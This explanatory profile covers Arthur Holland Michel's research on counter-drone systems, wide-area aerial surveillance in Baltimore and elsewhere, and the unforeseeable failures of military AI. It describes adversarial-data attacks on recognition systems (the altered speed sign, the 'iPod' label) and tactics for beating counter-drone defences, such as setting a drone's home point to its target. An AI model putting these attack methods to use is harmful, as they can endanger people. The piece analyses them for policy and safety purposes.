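# Arthur Holland Michel on drones, aerial surveillance and the unforeseeable failures of military AI

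## Holland Michel's career and the Center for the Study of the Drone

Arthur Holland Michel is a Peruvian-born journalist and researcher who works on drones, aerial surveillance and the military use of artificial intelligence. In 2012 he and Dan Gettinger founded the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College in New York State, and Holland Michel co-directed it until 2020. He later worked for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, the London policy institute Chatham House and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Just Security's author profile, *Arthur Holland Michel*, lists his June 2019 book *Eyes in the Sky*, about cameras that film whole cities from the air, and more than a dozen outlets he has written for, including The Economist, The Atlantic and Wired.

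### Counting drones in public

The two founders were still undergraduates when they started the Center. According to Bard College, they set it up with a group of faculty members and wanted scientists, social scientists, humanists and artists all to study drones. Holland Michel's own work seems to have reflected that aim. *Meet the World's No. 1 Drone Expert* (Stone, 2017) reports that his recent projects included curating Lady Gaga's flying dress for an exhibit at the Intrepid Museum in New York and interviewing a street artist about drone graffiti.

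Most of the Center's publications filled a gap in public information. In the 2010s, outsiders had few ways to find out how many drones were flying, who owned them or whether the defences against them worked. Small civilian drones did not have to carry transponders, the radio beacons that air traffic controllers use to follow airliners, so their flights left no routine trace. People on the ground could barely see the drones at a few hundred feet. Holland Michel (2019) reported in *Counter-Drone Systems* that none of the manufacturers of these defences he approached would give details of how their products had performed in real use, and that most did not disclose their prices.

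The Center compiled what it could from open sources. Its staff wrote a weekly round-up of drone news, which the robotics site Robohub carried; an instalment from September 2016 appears in Robohub's *Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College*. Holland Michel also co-wrote several reference reports, listed in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Arthur Holland Michel*: a primer on the main issues, an analysis of drone sightings and close encounters, a survey of local and state drone laws, and an assessment of military drones in 2016. In September 2019 the Center published *The Drone Databook*, an inventory of military drones by country, which found that at least 95 countries had them.

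The Center was independent of the companies whose products it counted, which mattered most for this work, but some of its money came from a government with an interest in the findings. The Peace Research Institute Oslo supported the counter-drone report under a programme that the Norwegian Ministry of Defence paid for. The Open Society Foundations gave general funding, and a vice president of the market-research firm Frost & Sullivan helped with the database.

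The Center for the Study of the Drone ended active operations in spring 2020, according to its *About* page. Its website is still online but no longer updated, so every count on it is now more than six years old.

### How a counter-drone system works

*Counter-Drone Systems* is the best technical example of the Center's method. Holland Michel published it in February 2018, with a second edition in December 2019. It covers equipment that detects small drones, disables them, or does both. Ordinary air defences are designed to detect large, fast aircraft and can miss something small, slow and low. In July 2016, a simple Russian-made drone flew into Israeli airspace from Syria and survived two Patriot missiles and an attack by a fighter jet.

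Holland Michel built the report from technical papers, written testimony, news stories and manufacturers' brochures, together with background interviews with officials, police and industry, and attendance at conferences, some of them closed. The first edition counted 235 products from 155 manufacturers in 33 countries. The second counted 537 products from 277 firms and partnerships in 38 countries. (Aviation Week's *Study* gives 227 companies, apparently a slip.)

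Holland Michel warned against reading those two totals as a market that had more than doubled in under two years. He had dropped 24 products that no longer seemed to be active, and some of the "new" ones had been on sale before February 2018 without his noticing. He should have been more cautious about a second comparison in the report, which set his 537 products beside the dozen or so systems found in a 2015 survey by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Sandia counted dedicated counter-drone systems that a customer could buy, while Holland Michel's database also included some products still in development and some older equipment that firms had adapted or simply re-advertised for the purpose. The market certainly grew, but the difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of how much.

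The table sets out the main techniques. Many products combine several, so the counts overlap.

| Technique | How it works | Products, 2019 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Sends out radio pulses and picks up their reflection from the drone | 147 | Can miss small drones and those near the ground |
| Radio-frequency sensor | Scans the frequencies that most drones use | 159 | Covers only the bands in its library; city interference degrades it |
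| Camera, visible or infrared | Picks out the drone's shape or its heat | 113 and 111 | Confuses drones with birds or aeroplanes; struggles in bad weather |
| Acoustic sensor | Matches motor noise against recordings of known drones | 34 | Has no match for a model outside the library |
| Jamming | Drowns the drone's control link or satellite navigation in noise | 259 | Can disrupt other people's communications and navigation |
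| Spoofing | Feeds the drone a false control or navigation signal | 31 | Hard to build; protected links resist it |
| Net | Entangles the drone or its rotors | 27 | Struggles with fast or erratic drones |
| Laser | Burns through a vital part of the airframe | 18 | Can endanger aircraft flying above |
| Collision drone | Rams the intruder | 8 | Struggles with fast or erratic drones; wreckage falls |

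Some makers also sell guns with ordinary or special ammunition, and others sell devices that fire microwave pulses to knock out a drone's electronics.

These parts work in sequence. A wide-area sensor such as a radar detects an object, then "cross-cues" a second sensor, usually a camera, which confirms that the object is a drone, locates it and may show whether it carries explosives. A person decides how to respond. If they choose to intercept, a jammer, net or other device brings the drone down or sends it away. Somebody then has to collect a downed drone, with a bomb-disposal team if it might be armed, and carefully even if it is not, because a damaged lithium battery can catch fire.

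### Where the chain breaks

Different types of sensor fail in different situations, which is a good reason to use several at once. But of the 323 products in the database that could detect drones, 190 appeared to rely on a single type. Combining sensors does not solve every problem. Radar, cameras and some radio sensors all need a clear line of sight, and between city buildings a drone may be in view for only a couple of seconds. The software that tracks moving objects in radar and camera data can also fail to track a drone that hovers or climbs straight up.

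Operators also have to decide how sensitive to make a drone-detection system. If they set the threshold low enough to catch every drone, birds and clutter also set off the alarm, eventually so often that the system becomes unusable. If they raise it, the system misses some drones. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found in tests that sorting real detections from false ones in cluttered surroundings took "a high level of manpower", so a more sensitive system means more work for the people watching the screen.

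Detecting a drone correctly is easier than working out what it is for. At the 2019 Super Bowl, an FBI team came within seconds of acting against a drone that belonged to an authorised film crew. The team also found that it could usually locate the pilot and ask them to stop, which was a simpler remedy. Holland Michel expected remote identification, a requirement that drones broadcast who and where their operators are, to reduce the number of careless fliers in the long run, leaving a smaller number of people who mean harm and know how to get round the rules.

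Once they identify a drone, the operators have little time to judge intent, weigh the danger of acting, and act. Holland Michel gives the example of a system guarding a crowd that can identify a drone at 750 metres. At 15 metres per second, a fairly standard speed for a commercial drone in 2019, the drone covers that distance in 50 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the speed of an experimental drone that the Pentagon's research agency was then developing, it takes 37.5 seconds.

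Stopping a drone is also dangerous. A drone that loses a rotor can fall on people below, and a projectile that misses can hit something else. Jamming near an airport can interrupt air traffic control, and interference with satellite navigation threatens the aircraft that rely on it. Many commercial drones fly back to a stored "home" position when they lose their control link, so an attacker can set the target as home. Jamming the drone then sends its bomb to the place the jammer was supposed to protect. Many systems also fail against large numbers of drones. Ten drones will get past a launcher with five nets, whether software coordinates them or ten people each fly one.

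There was little evidence that interception worked. In 2017 a Pentagon organisation ran a five-day exercise in which defence firms and start-ups tried their products on drones about 200 metres away. It found that the drones were "very resilient against damage" and that most of the systems needed further development. US security officials told Holland Michel, on background, that a large proportion of the products they were offered did not perform as advertised. His database should be read with this in mind, because without operational data it could record little more than what companies claimed to sell.

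The law was slow to adapt to counter-drone technology. In 2019 only four US federal departments (Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security) could legally bring down drones. Anyone else risked breaking the Wiretap Act by jamming a drone, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by spoofing it, or the Aircraft Sabotage Act, which carries prison sentences, by destroying it. It was unclear whether a police officer who shot down a drone in an emergency would have immunity. Detection was legally doubtful too, because a sensor that downloads a drone's location data may be intercepting a communication. The FAA said in May 2019 that it could not confirm that any detection system was legal. British law posed similar problems.

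Several of these weaknesses were still visible in 2026. In September the Police Executive Research Forum, a Washington think tank on policing, reported that New York's police log roughly 23,000 illegal drone flights a month. SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026) recounts that finding, along with press reports that unauthorised drones were flying into football stadiums on game days and that authorities had seized hundreds near that summer's World Cup matches. Seizures on that scale suggest that the authorities have become better at finding drones or their pilots. The New York total is less informative because it leaves out any flights the sensors missed.

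Jamming has the clearest remaining gap. Holland Michel pointed out in 2019 that a radio jammer does nothing to a drone that flies without a radio link, though drones able to navigate without outside signals were then largely a research subject. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, relays New York Times reporting that an experimental Russian drone under full AI guidance killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station but hit a wall first. A drone that no pilot is steering has no control link to cut, but jamming is not obsolete. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* explains that the most sophisticated AI models will probably need computing power outside the drone, and therefore a connection that an enemy can jam,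 while models small enough to run on board can avoid jamming but do less.

### From drones to military AI

If the reporting is right, the Zaporizhzhia drone was an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons became Holland Michel's main subject after the Center closed. By September 2020 he was an associate researcher in UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme and had written *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of how far people can predict and understand military AI. UNIDIR announced the study in *Mystery Machines* and released it on 22 September, during a meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts, the UN forum in Geneva where states discuss rules for lethal autonomous weapons. A second UNIDIR study followed, on failures that come from data.

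He held the UNIDIR post alongside a senior fellowship at the Carnegie Council, according to his author page in Defense One's *Author Archive*. The Council was already calling him a senior fellow in April 2020, and the speakers' bureau Thinking Heads dates the fellowship from 2020 to 2024. Carnegie Council's *Arthur Holland Michel* now lists him as a former fellow and describes his research for Chatham House and the ICRC as current. The profile is undated, though, and the main publications from the two collaborations are a few years old. *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023), written for Chatham House, critiques common beliefs behind AI policy. He wrote *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024) for the ICRC.

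The ICRC paper deals with decision-support systems, software that analyses data and gives people assessments or recommendations, for example on what to attack, but does not itself attack. According to the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* page, such tools still strongly influence the person who decides. That matters legally because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires the people who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Whether software supports decisions or carries out attacks itself depends more on how an army uses it than on the software. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* notes that a program that recognises targets could control a weapon directly or suggest a target to an officer.

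## How cameras came to watch whole cities from the air

Before he turned to military AI, Holland Michel spent about four years studying wide-area motion imagery, the subject of his book *Eyes in the Sky*. The technology films a city-sized area at once from the air, and operators store the video so that they can follow any vehicle or person in it forwards or backwards in time. An ordinary drone camera works more like a telescope, he told Goldstein (2019) in an interview for Longreads. It gives a close view of one person or car and misses whatever happens a few blocks away.

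### From a film to Gorgon Stare

The idea of watching whole cities from the air came from the thriller *Enemy of the State*, in which the National Security Agency hunts a lawyer with a satellite that can follow him anywhere. An engineer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government facility in California, saw the film in 1998 and left his supervisor a message the same night. His team strapped a few digital video cameras together and flew them on a helicopter. They hoped to monitor suspected nuclear sites, but government agencies showed little interest.

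Roadside bombs in Iraq changed that. Holland Michel told the story in a June 2019 talk at the Carnegie Council. The CIA had asked the JASONs, a group of civilian scientists who advise the US government, how to stop the bombings, and they came round to the idea of finding the people behind the bombs. When one of them wished aloud for a way to watch the whole city at once, a Livermore engineer named John Marion stood up and said he had one. It would work like this:

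1. An aircraft circles over the city and records everything in view.
2. After an explosion, analysts find it in the footage and run the recording backwards until they see somebody plant the bomb.
3. They follow that person or car further back to its starting point, and then forwards from the planting to wherever it went next.
4. They look for other vehicles that visited the same addresses, and follow those too.

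The fourth step extends the search from one bomber to a network. Mistakes are easiest to make here, because a cousin or a delivery driver who stops at the house looks the same from above as an accomplice.

The Army built Constant Hawk, the Marines had Angel Fire, and the Air Force developed Gorgon Stare, which Reaper drones carry. Askonas (2019) recounts in *All Activities Monitored*, a review of the book for The New Atlantis, that even at two frames a second the files were so large that staff at first carried them to the United States on hard drives. Gorgon Stare later got a much more powerful camera, ARGUS-IS, made by BAE Systems. Ten of these were flying over Afghanistan in 2014, according to Salon's *A new book reveals just how sophisticated surveillance has become*.

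It is hard to know how well any of this worked because operational information is classified. Nobody would tell Holland Michel how many insurgents the cameras had helped to catch or how many soldiers they had saved. In his talk, he said that four aircraft of another system, Blue Devil, accounted for the killing or capture of 1,200 suspected insurgents in three years, a number he called staggering. The figure should probably carry less weight, since Salon traces what looks like the same one to an engineer's boast online and adds that the Air Force repeatedly declined to make any claims about results. It is also a count of suspects, some of whom may not have been insurgents. Askonas considers the tactical effect "tremendous" but concedes that innocent people sometimes got caught up in it.

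### More pixels than anyone can watch

ARGUS uses the same sort of image chip as a phone camera, only many more of them. Its developers' own paper, *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas*, describes 368 chips of five megapixels each, arranged behind four sets of lenses. Software uses the overlaps between neighbouring chips to join their images into one picture and even out the brightness. At the intended level of detail, each pixel covers a patch of ground 15 centimetres across. The area follows from those figures:

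- The whole camera has 368 × 5 million = 1.84 billion pixels.
- A kilometre is about 6,667 pixels long, so a square kilometre needs 6,667 × 6,667, or about 44.4 million.
- 1.84 billion ÷ 44.4 million gives about 41 square kilometres.

That agrees with the 40 square kilometres that Silicon Chip's *The Amazing ARGUS-IS Surveillance System* gives for an early version. The magazine puts the later coverage at about 100 square kilometres. With the same number of pixels, each pixel would have to cover ground about 23 centimetres across, so the wider view would show less detail.

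Published frame rates for the camera differ. sUAS News' *Autonomous Real-time Ground Ubiquitous Surveillance* (2010) gives 15 frames a second, and at that rate the camera produces 27.6 billion pixels a second. New Atlas gives 12 frames a second and 12 bits per pixel, which comes to about 22 billion pixels, or 33 gigabytes, a second.

The radio link to the ground carried 274 million bits a second, roughly a thousandth of that. So the aircraft sent down only the parts that users asked for, as at least 65 video windows of 640 by 480 pixels. Together these hold about 20 million pixels, or 1% of the full picture. At full detail, each window shows a patch of ground 96 metres by 72. Covering the whole view at that detail would take about 6,000 windows, and nearly as many people if each person can watch only one. Users could widen a window, but they would lose the detail that justified the camera.

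One of Holland Michel's sources summed up the problem: "it takes a million people to watch a million people." Holland Michel therefore expected automation to matter more than better cameras. With it, an analyst could click on a car and see within moments everywhere it had been and every other car connected with it, work that had taken the CIA weeks. Software could also search the whole city for driving that seems suspicious, such as aimless circling or sudden U-turns. Holland Michel drove this way himself when he got lost on his way to visit a company developing such software. He later wrote at length about the errors of automated recognition.

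He also expected fusion, the combining of aerial footage with other data. A camera high enough to cover a city shows a person as a dot. The dot's path shows where the person went, and a street camera or license plate reader along the route can show who it was. He wrote in the book that "there may be nowhere to hide" in a "fully fused city". He later led work on fusion at the Carnegie Council, whose *Mapping the Impact of Fusion* examines police software that correlates surveillance data from many sources.

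### Over American cities

The cameras had flown over the United States from the start, because the engineers tested them there. By 2008 they had flown in live trials over football games and NASCAR races. Angel Fire's designer, Ross McNutt, left the military and founded Persistent Surveillance Systems, which sold aerial surveillance to police. Route Fifty's *Mass Surveillance Is Coming to a City Near You* (2019) recounts his 2012 trial over Compton, California. He began flying over Baltimore early in 2016.

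The Texas billionaire John Arnold paid for the Baltimore flights, so the police did not need city money or the approval that came with it. Neither the mayor nor the council knew. Holland Michel visited the operations centre while the flights were still secret and sat at the back of a briefing, where he had been told to keep quiet. An analyst showed detectives how the company had tracked a group of killers away from a shooting, and one detective called it the best briefing he had ever seen. Afterwards Holland Michel stood in a street he had just zoomed in on from the control room, among people who had no idea that a camera was watching them, and thought it "just felt wrong".

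News reports exposed the programme in August 2016, and public anger ended it. The Police Foundation, a policing research group, later concluded that the flights had not been secret, according to Baltimore Fishbowl. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the fact that neither residents nor their elected leaders knew about the flights for months. There was also little evidence that the programme had succeeded. Advocates said the flights had produced information on 105 crimes and identified 73 suspect people and vehicles, but these figures do not show how many cases led to convictions.

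Baltimore tried again, this time publicly. The police held a community meeting, moved others online when the pandemic began, and ran the flights from May to October 2020. Arnold's foundation paid. The Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) describes the program. Planes photographed about 32 square miles (83 square kilometres) once a second, only by day, and each person appeared as a single pixel. Although the work was limited to murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings, following the dots by hand took 15 to 25 analysts, working in two shifts, seven days a week. They aimed to give detectives a first briefing within 18 hours.

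The programme's results were modest. RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small* (2021) estimated that it may have helped police solve 11 additional serious crimes. It supplied evidence on only 10% of the crimes it was meant for, partly because one of the three planned planes never flew. Among cases that police had not solved within a day, the clearance rate was 7 percentage points higher for those with aerial evidence than for similar cases without it. That difference is statistically significant, but the planes flew only in daylight, which may itself help detectives. If the police spent all of the roughly $3.7 million they initially requested, each additional solved crime cost around $335,000. RAND drew no conclusion about overall effectiveness because that required citywide data, which it expected to assess by April 2022.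 Arnold's foundation also paid for the evaluation.

RAND's account does support Holland Michel's point about fusion. The images were too coarse to identify anyone, and analysts often got their leads by following a dot until it passed a street camera or a license-plate reader.

Other flights were less open. In Defense One's *Military-Style Surveillance Technology Is Being Tested in American Cities* (2019), Holland Michel reported that an Air Force special operations squadron had spent more than 50 hours circling over Seattle in the summer of 2017, sometimes staying over a single neighbourhood for four or five hours. The Canadian firm PV Labs had flown a camera over Charlotte and Wilmington, North Carolina, and the Air Force had recorded Ohio State University's campus in Columbus. BuzzFeed News' *This Shadowy Company Is Flying Spy Planes Over US Cities* also describes three weeks of daily flights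 with such a camera over Wilmington.

### The ruling against Baltimore

When the book came out, US law did little to restrict this kind of surveillance. The Supreme Court had allowed police to observe from public airspace without a warrant. But Holland Michel told his Carnegie Council audience that there would be "a reasonable case" for a challenge based on *Carpenter*, a 2018 decision about phone records. Baltimore activists brought that challenge in April 2020. In June 2021 an appeals court ruled for them by eight votes to seven, according to the ABA Journal's *Spy plane surveillance violates Fourth Amendment, en banc appeals court rules*.

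The Fourth Circuit majority began by distinguishing between following a single trip and recording a person's movements over time. In 1983 the Supreme Court had let police follow a car with a radio beeper, since anyone could have seen the journey. In 2012 five justices thought 28 days of satellite tracking was different, and *Carpenter* then held that people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their movements, even if each movement is public. Baltimore kept its images for at least 45 days, so police could pick anyone after the fact and look up where they had been. The Fourth Circuit compared this to fitting everyone in the city with an ankle monitor.

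A lower court had held that the footage showed only anonymous dots that vanished every evening. The appeals judges replied that the phone and satellite records in the earlier cases had gaps as well. Most people start and end the day at home, so an analyst who loses a dot at sunset can often find it at the same door the next morning. The judges also cited a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four random location points were enough to identify 95% of them. I see no flaw in this reasoning as far as identification goes.

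Evidence from the pilot supported the judges' view. The Policing Project (2020) at New York University, which audited the programme, found that one investigation had recorded who came and went at the home of a suspect's mother for two days. Another had recorded eleven stops a car made over three days. The court noted these findings but did not rely on them.

The ruling covers only police who use weeks of stored footage without a warrant. It leaves short-term tracking alone, so a city might still defend a system that deletes its images within hours. It binds courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. The Fourth Amendment restrains only governments, and some of the people flying these cameras are private citizens. One engineer told Holland Michel that he had flown his own plane over the 2014 protests that followed the police shooting of Michael Brown near St. Louis.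 He said he was only testing tracking software, but he had called the protesters "thugs" and said he would have told the police about anything that concerned him.

### Holland Michel's rules, and his reviewers

Holland Michel does not want a ban. He once saw four people shoot a 19-year-old in Brooklyn and escape, and he thinks a camera overhead could have led police to them. He also points to stranded flood victims, forest fires and checks on the police themselves: in Baltimore the footage recorded police shootings, and it undercut the grounds for searching one person's house. His condition is that strict rules come with the camera. The book's closing proposals, as Salon and Drone Wars UK's *Book Review ‘Eyes In The Sky’* summarise them, are these:

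- Governments and companies should be open about the surveillance and accountable for it.
- Communities should consent to it, and it should have clear goals.
- Operators should protect the recordings and dispose of them.
- AI should have only a limited part in decisions about using force or about probable cause, the legal threshold for a search or arrest.

In his talk he also favoured logging who opens the footage and what they look at, and giving people a right to see recordings of themselves. He told Goldstein that residents, police, manufacturers, oversight bodies and civil-society groups should write the detailed rules together.

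Baltimore's second programme tested several of these ideas, and the deletion rule failed. In 2016 the city was supposed to delete unneeded footage after 30 days, but some crime occurred every day, so the police could keep everything. In 2020 the limit was 45 days, and the auditors found the same loophole, because one relevant request could preserve the whole day's images. Such a rule needs to limit how much of a day's footage a case can justify keeping. The police and the company showed that this was possible after the pilot, when they cut the archive to 14.2% of its images by keeping only those close in time and place to a tracked route.

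Friedman and Citron (2024), two law professors writing in the Virginia Law Review, propose similar requirements for indiscriminate data surveillance and add that it must be effective. Baltimore would have struggled to meet that requirement, based on RAND's preliminary figures.

Kirkus Reviews called *Eyes in the Sky* skilled and "mildly alarmist", and complained that it reveals little about how well the cameras work in battle. Secrecy is a fair explanation, but it also prevents readers from weighing the military benefits Holland Michel grants against the harms. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns on the use of armed drones, thought he skimmed over technical details and did not dwell on civil liberties. It made allowance for classified material, but that only partly excuses the missing details, because the ARGUS developers had published their chip count, resolution and radio link. On civil liberties,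 his examples, from the engineer over the protests to his own U-turns, arguably do more than a lecture would. The group also asked what would justify such a system in Britain, where gun crime is much lower, and general rules about transparency do not answer that.

Askonas asked whether a society can prevent a dangerous technology at all, given that the builders of this one were inspired by a film about its abuse. Holland Michel argued in his talk that people cannot stop the technology and need to keep up with it. Baltimore's experience suggests that they can at least stop its use. The city's new mayor opposed the flights, and officials ended the contract in February 2021, four months before the court ruled.

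### The forecast in 2026

In the book, Holland Michel predicts that most major developed cities will "someday" live under some form of wide-area surveillance. He gives no date, so the forecast could still come true, but so far there is little public evidence that any major city has adopted a permanent airborne camera of this kind since Baltimore gave up its own. He had allowed for that outcome, telling audiences in 2019 that the public might refuse such surveillance.

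Cost was one reason to expect otherwise. Cameras that once weighed more than a thousand pounds had shrunk to 30 pounds, and an engineer told Holland Michel that 76 small drones could cover Manhattan. But small drones cannot stay up for long, as Holland Michel said in the same talk, so watching Manhattan continuously would take many more than 76.

The law has also moved towards more protection in some places. In 2024 Alaska's Supreme Court rejected the argument that police may photograph a home from a plane through a telephoto lens because any passenger could take a picture, DroneDJ (2024) reported. Holland Michel had used almost the same comparison in 2019 to show how little protection people had from aerial surveillance. The Alaska decision rests on the state's constitution, so it does not protect people in other states.

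The forecast looks stronger for cameras on the ground. Holland Michel warned in 2019 that a dense enough network of street cameras with face recognition could follow people across a city without any aircraft. Licence plate readers do something similar for cars, though with gaps between the cameras. According to an opinion article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), at least 100 cities have rejected these readers, most of them turning down cameras from the company Flock, but some cities have simply replaced Flock's cameras with a competitor's. Whether the forecast is coming true therefore depends a good deal on whether "some form" of wide-area surveillance includes a network of separate cameras linked by software.

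## Why military AI fails in ways that testing cannot foresee

Holland Michel's two studies for UNIDIR together argue that military AI will fail in ways nobody can list in advance, so tests before use cannot fully establish that it is safe or lawful. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) sets out what it means to predict or understand an AI system. *Known Unknowns* (2021) explains why the data a machine collects in war will sooner or later make such predictions wrong. These failures differ from errors that designers can foresee, such as when software that flags aimless driving as suspicious flags someone who is merely lost, as Holland Michel once was.

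### What people can predict about a machine

One of Holland Michel's examples, which Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, quotes at length, is a drone that flies by itself through a network of tunnels and maps them. The people who send it in might want to predict three things:

- Technical predictability is how far they can count on the drone to perform as it did in testing, for instance by drawing equally accurate maps.
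- Operational predictability is how far they can anticipate its individual actions, such as which way it turns at a fork.
- Predictability of effects is how far they can anticipate the results, such as how people hiding in the tunnels react to it.

The drone can be high in technical predictability and low in operational predictability. Nobody outside knows what is in the tunnels, so nobody knows exactly what the drone will do there, however well its makers have tested it. Holland Michel thinks all autonomous systems have some of this unpredictability by design, because people use them in situations they cannot plan for.

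Reliability, by contrast, measures how rarely a system fails. Even if the drone completes 99 of every 100 flights, its crew cannot tell from that record which flight will go wrong, or whether the drone will crash or send back a false map. A less reliable drone could be safer if it failed only in thick dust, because its crew could keep it out of dusty tunnels.

Many governments and engineers say that military AI should be "explainable", but Holland Michel prefers "understandable". His reasons, which Marijan (2025) quotes in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, are that the word covers the person's capacity to understand as well as the system's technical properties, and that it does not suggest the machine is an agent giving an account of itself. With the same software, an engineer who has a week to study the logs may understand an action that baffles a soldier who has ten seconds to respond to it.

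Predictability and understandability vary with the user, the surroundings and the task, so no single level of either is enough for every use. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude that neither is fixed or universally measurable. A drone predictable enough to map an empty mine, for example, may not be predictable enough to choose targets in a town.

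Holland Michel therefore proposed work towards standards instead of a standard. *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI* lists his five "avenues for action":

1. Agree on common terms for predictability and understandability.
2. Look at what civilian projects have done on both.
3. Study what determines the appropriate level of each.
4. Develop standard metrics to grade them.
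5. Find out whether training and testing can give people a robust understanding of AI and allow for its unpredictability.

The fourth proposal can work without a universal threshold, since a shared scale would let a state set a higher bar for one use than for another. But it is the hardest to carry out. Spazian and her co-authors called such metrics an open technical challenge in 2021, and in 2026 lawyers were still discussing how to measure the opacity of AI systems.

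### Four kinds of bad data

An autonomous system acts on data it collects while operating. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argues that these data need to be complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used to build and test the system. These conditions are hard to meet in war. Holland Michel groups the common problems into four data issues. Most of the cases below come from a Popular Science article on the study, *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*.

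Some people have suggested limiting autonomous weapons to attacks on other machines, such as uncrewed drones, but this rule does little to protect people whom the weapon cannot detect. Holland Michel replied that such a weapon might collect incomplete data about a building and end up targeting the people there.

Low-quality data may cover the whole scene but lack the detail needed to interpret it. For example, an infrared sensor could detect heat from several radiators close together, and the software could classify them as a group of people.

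An enemy can supply false data. Researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in what Popular Science calls self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. Other researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition program identified it as an iPod. The magazine gives the hypothetical example of a bomb with "soccer ball" written on it, which a mine-clearing robot might pass by. Such tricks are cheap and need no access to the machine's software.

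Finally, the data may be sound but unlike anything the system encountered in development. A camera trained in the desert glare of a missile range might misread the reflection of a headlight on a foggy morning. Popular Science describes an October 2020 video in which a military sensor company demonstrated its targeting software. An executive boasted that the software could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but it marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets. The magazine treats this as a gap between training and use, though poor image quality could also have caused it. Whatever the cause, the error occurred without enemy interference, in a demonstration the company had chosen to present.

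### How an error reaches people who cannot see it

A machine's error can do more damage when the machine passes it on to people who have not seen the underlying data. Holland Michel described a reconnaissance drone that receives false or poor data and wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers elsewhere get only the rating. They do not know it is wrong, may have no time to check it in a fast-moving fight, and may harm civilians if they fire.

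Testing helps only with the errors it reveals. If a camera confused trees with people during trials, its users could watch for that mistake. But if nobody had tested the infrared sensor on clustered radiators, users would have no particular reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

Failures are harder to foresee in connected systems. Spazian and her co-authors warn that hidden interactions, such as those between drones in a swarm, can produce feedback loops that no component would produce alone. Added safeguards can also backfire because they make a system more complicated and may encourage people to accept its output without checking.

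### What a clean test record proves

A calculation, not taken from Holland Michel, illustrates the value and limit of testing. Suppose a targeting system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

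This holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Suppose that all 3,000 took place in clear weather and that 1% of real uses will take place in fog. The trials give no information about fog, where the failure rate could be anything up to 100%. The upper limit for all uses together is then:

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

That is eleven times the original figure. More trials in clear weather would barely help, because even an unlimited number could not bring the limit below 1%. Testing in fog would address this problem, but Holland Michel is concerned with conditions that nobody thinks to test, which an enemy has every reason to look for.

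The law asks states for assurance all the same. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or adopts a weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. For an autonomous weapon, Spazian and her co-authors say, such a review would have to:

- anticipate how the system will perform in its intended tasks and surroundings, measure its reliability, and identify what could make it fail, including false data from an enemy
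- model how it could fail and what the effects would be
- check that the training and testing conditions closely match the intended conditions of use, and that they contain no harmful bias
- judge whether the people using the system could anticipate problems or respond to them.

They conclude that existing test methods are poorly suited to this and need a significant overhaul. If the system keeps learning after the review, the reviewers may also have to revise their findings regularly. To show why testing needs to match use, Marijan gives the example of an army that might take a reconnaissance system that works well in Ukraine and send it to a desert. She favours recertifying a system before any such move, which would deal with a change of country but not with something unexpected in the country already approved.

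### The responsibility paradox

Holland Michel calls these failures "known unknowns". People know that some will come, but not what form they will take or when.

Unforeseeable failures make it hard to assign legal responsibility. In Holland Michel's analysis, an army that tests a weapon properly and finds no sign of a particular data issue has no duty to prepare for that issue, and if it later causes civilian deaths, nobody can reasonably be accused of ignoring the risk. But everyone involved knew that all autonomous systems fail in some way, which might be a reason to say they should have anticipated harm.

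The paradox seems less severe for a whole programme than for a single attack. Take a system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, which would probably need some luck to pass the tests imagined above. Over 10,000 uses it will fail about ten times. The ministry that buys the system can foresee that total, even though the officer who launches it on a given day cannot foresee a failure. The ministry could reasonably have to justify accepting that many failures, even if it could not have prevented any particular one. Spazian and her co-authors lend some support to this view when they note that many critical decisions about force come well before an attack and that responsibility need not rest with one person.

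The ministry's estimate would still be only as good as its tests, and the true figure could be far higher in conditions they didn't cover. Excusing armies based on what their tests revealed would also reward those that test less thoroughly, unless the law requires thorough testing and somebody checks that it happened.

### Would explanations help?

If nobody can list all the ways a system might fail, the law could instead require that people be able to find out why it acts as it does. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues for such a duty, which would prohibit some kinds of system outright, help reviewers scrutinise new weapons, and make it easier to assign blame afterwards.

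Wood, a philosopher, is more cautious, and thinks explanations help the engineers who design and repair a system but do much less for the people who use it in combat. When a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation. An advance list of everything that might affect its choices would be either incomplete or too long to use.

Explanations can also mislead a person who does supervise an AI system. Wood and Holland Michel both discuss a program that produced heat maps showing which parts of a dog photograph supported a given label. The map for "Siberian husky" looked much like the map for "transverse flute". Wood fears that armies will treat explainability as a "check box" and then give systems to people who barely know them.

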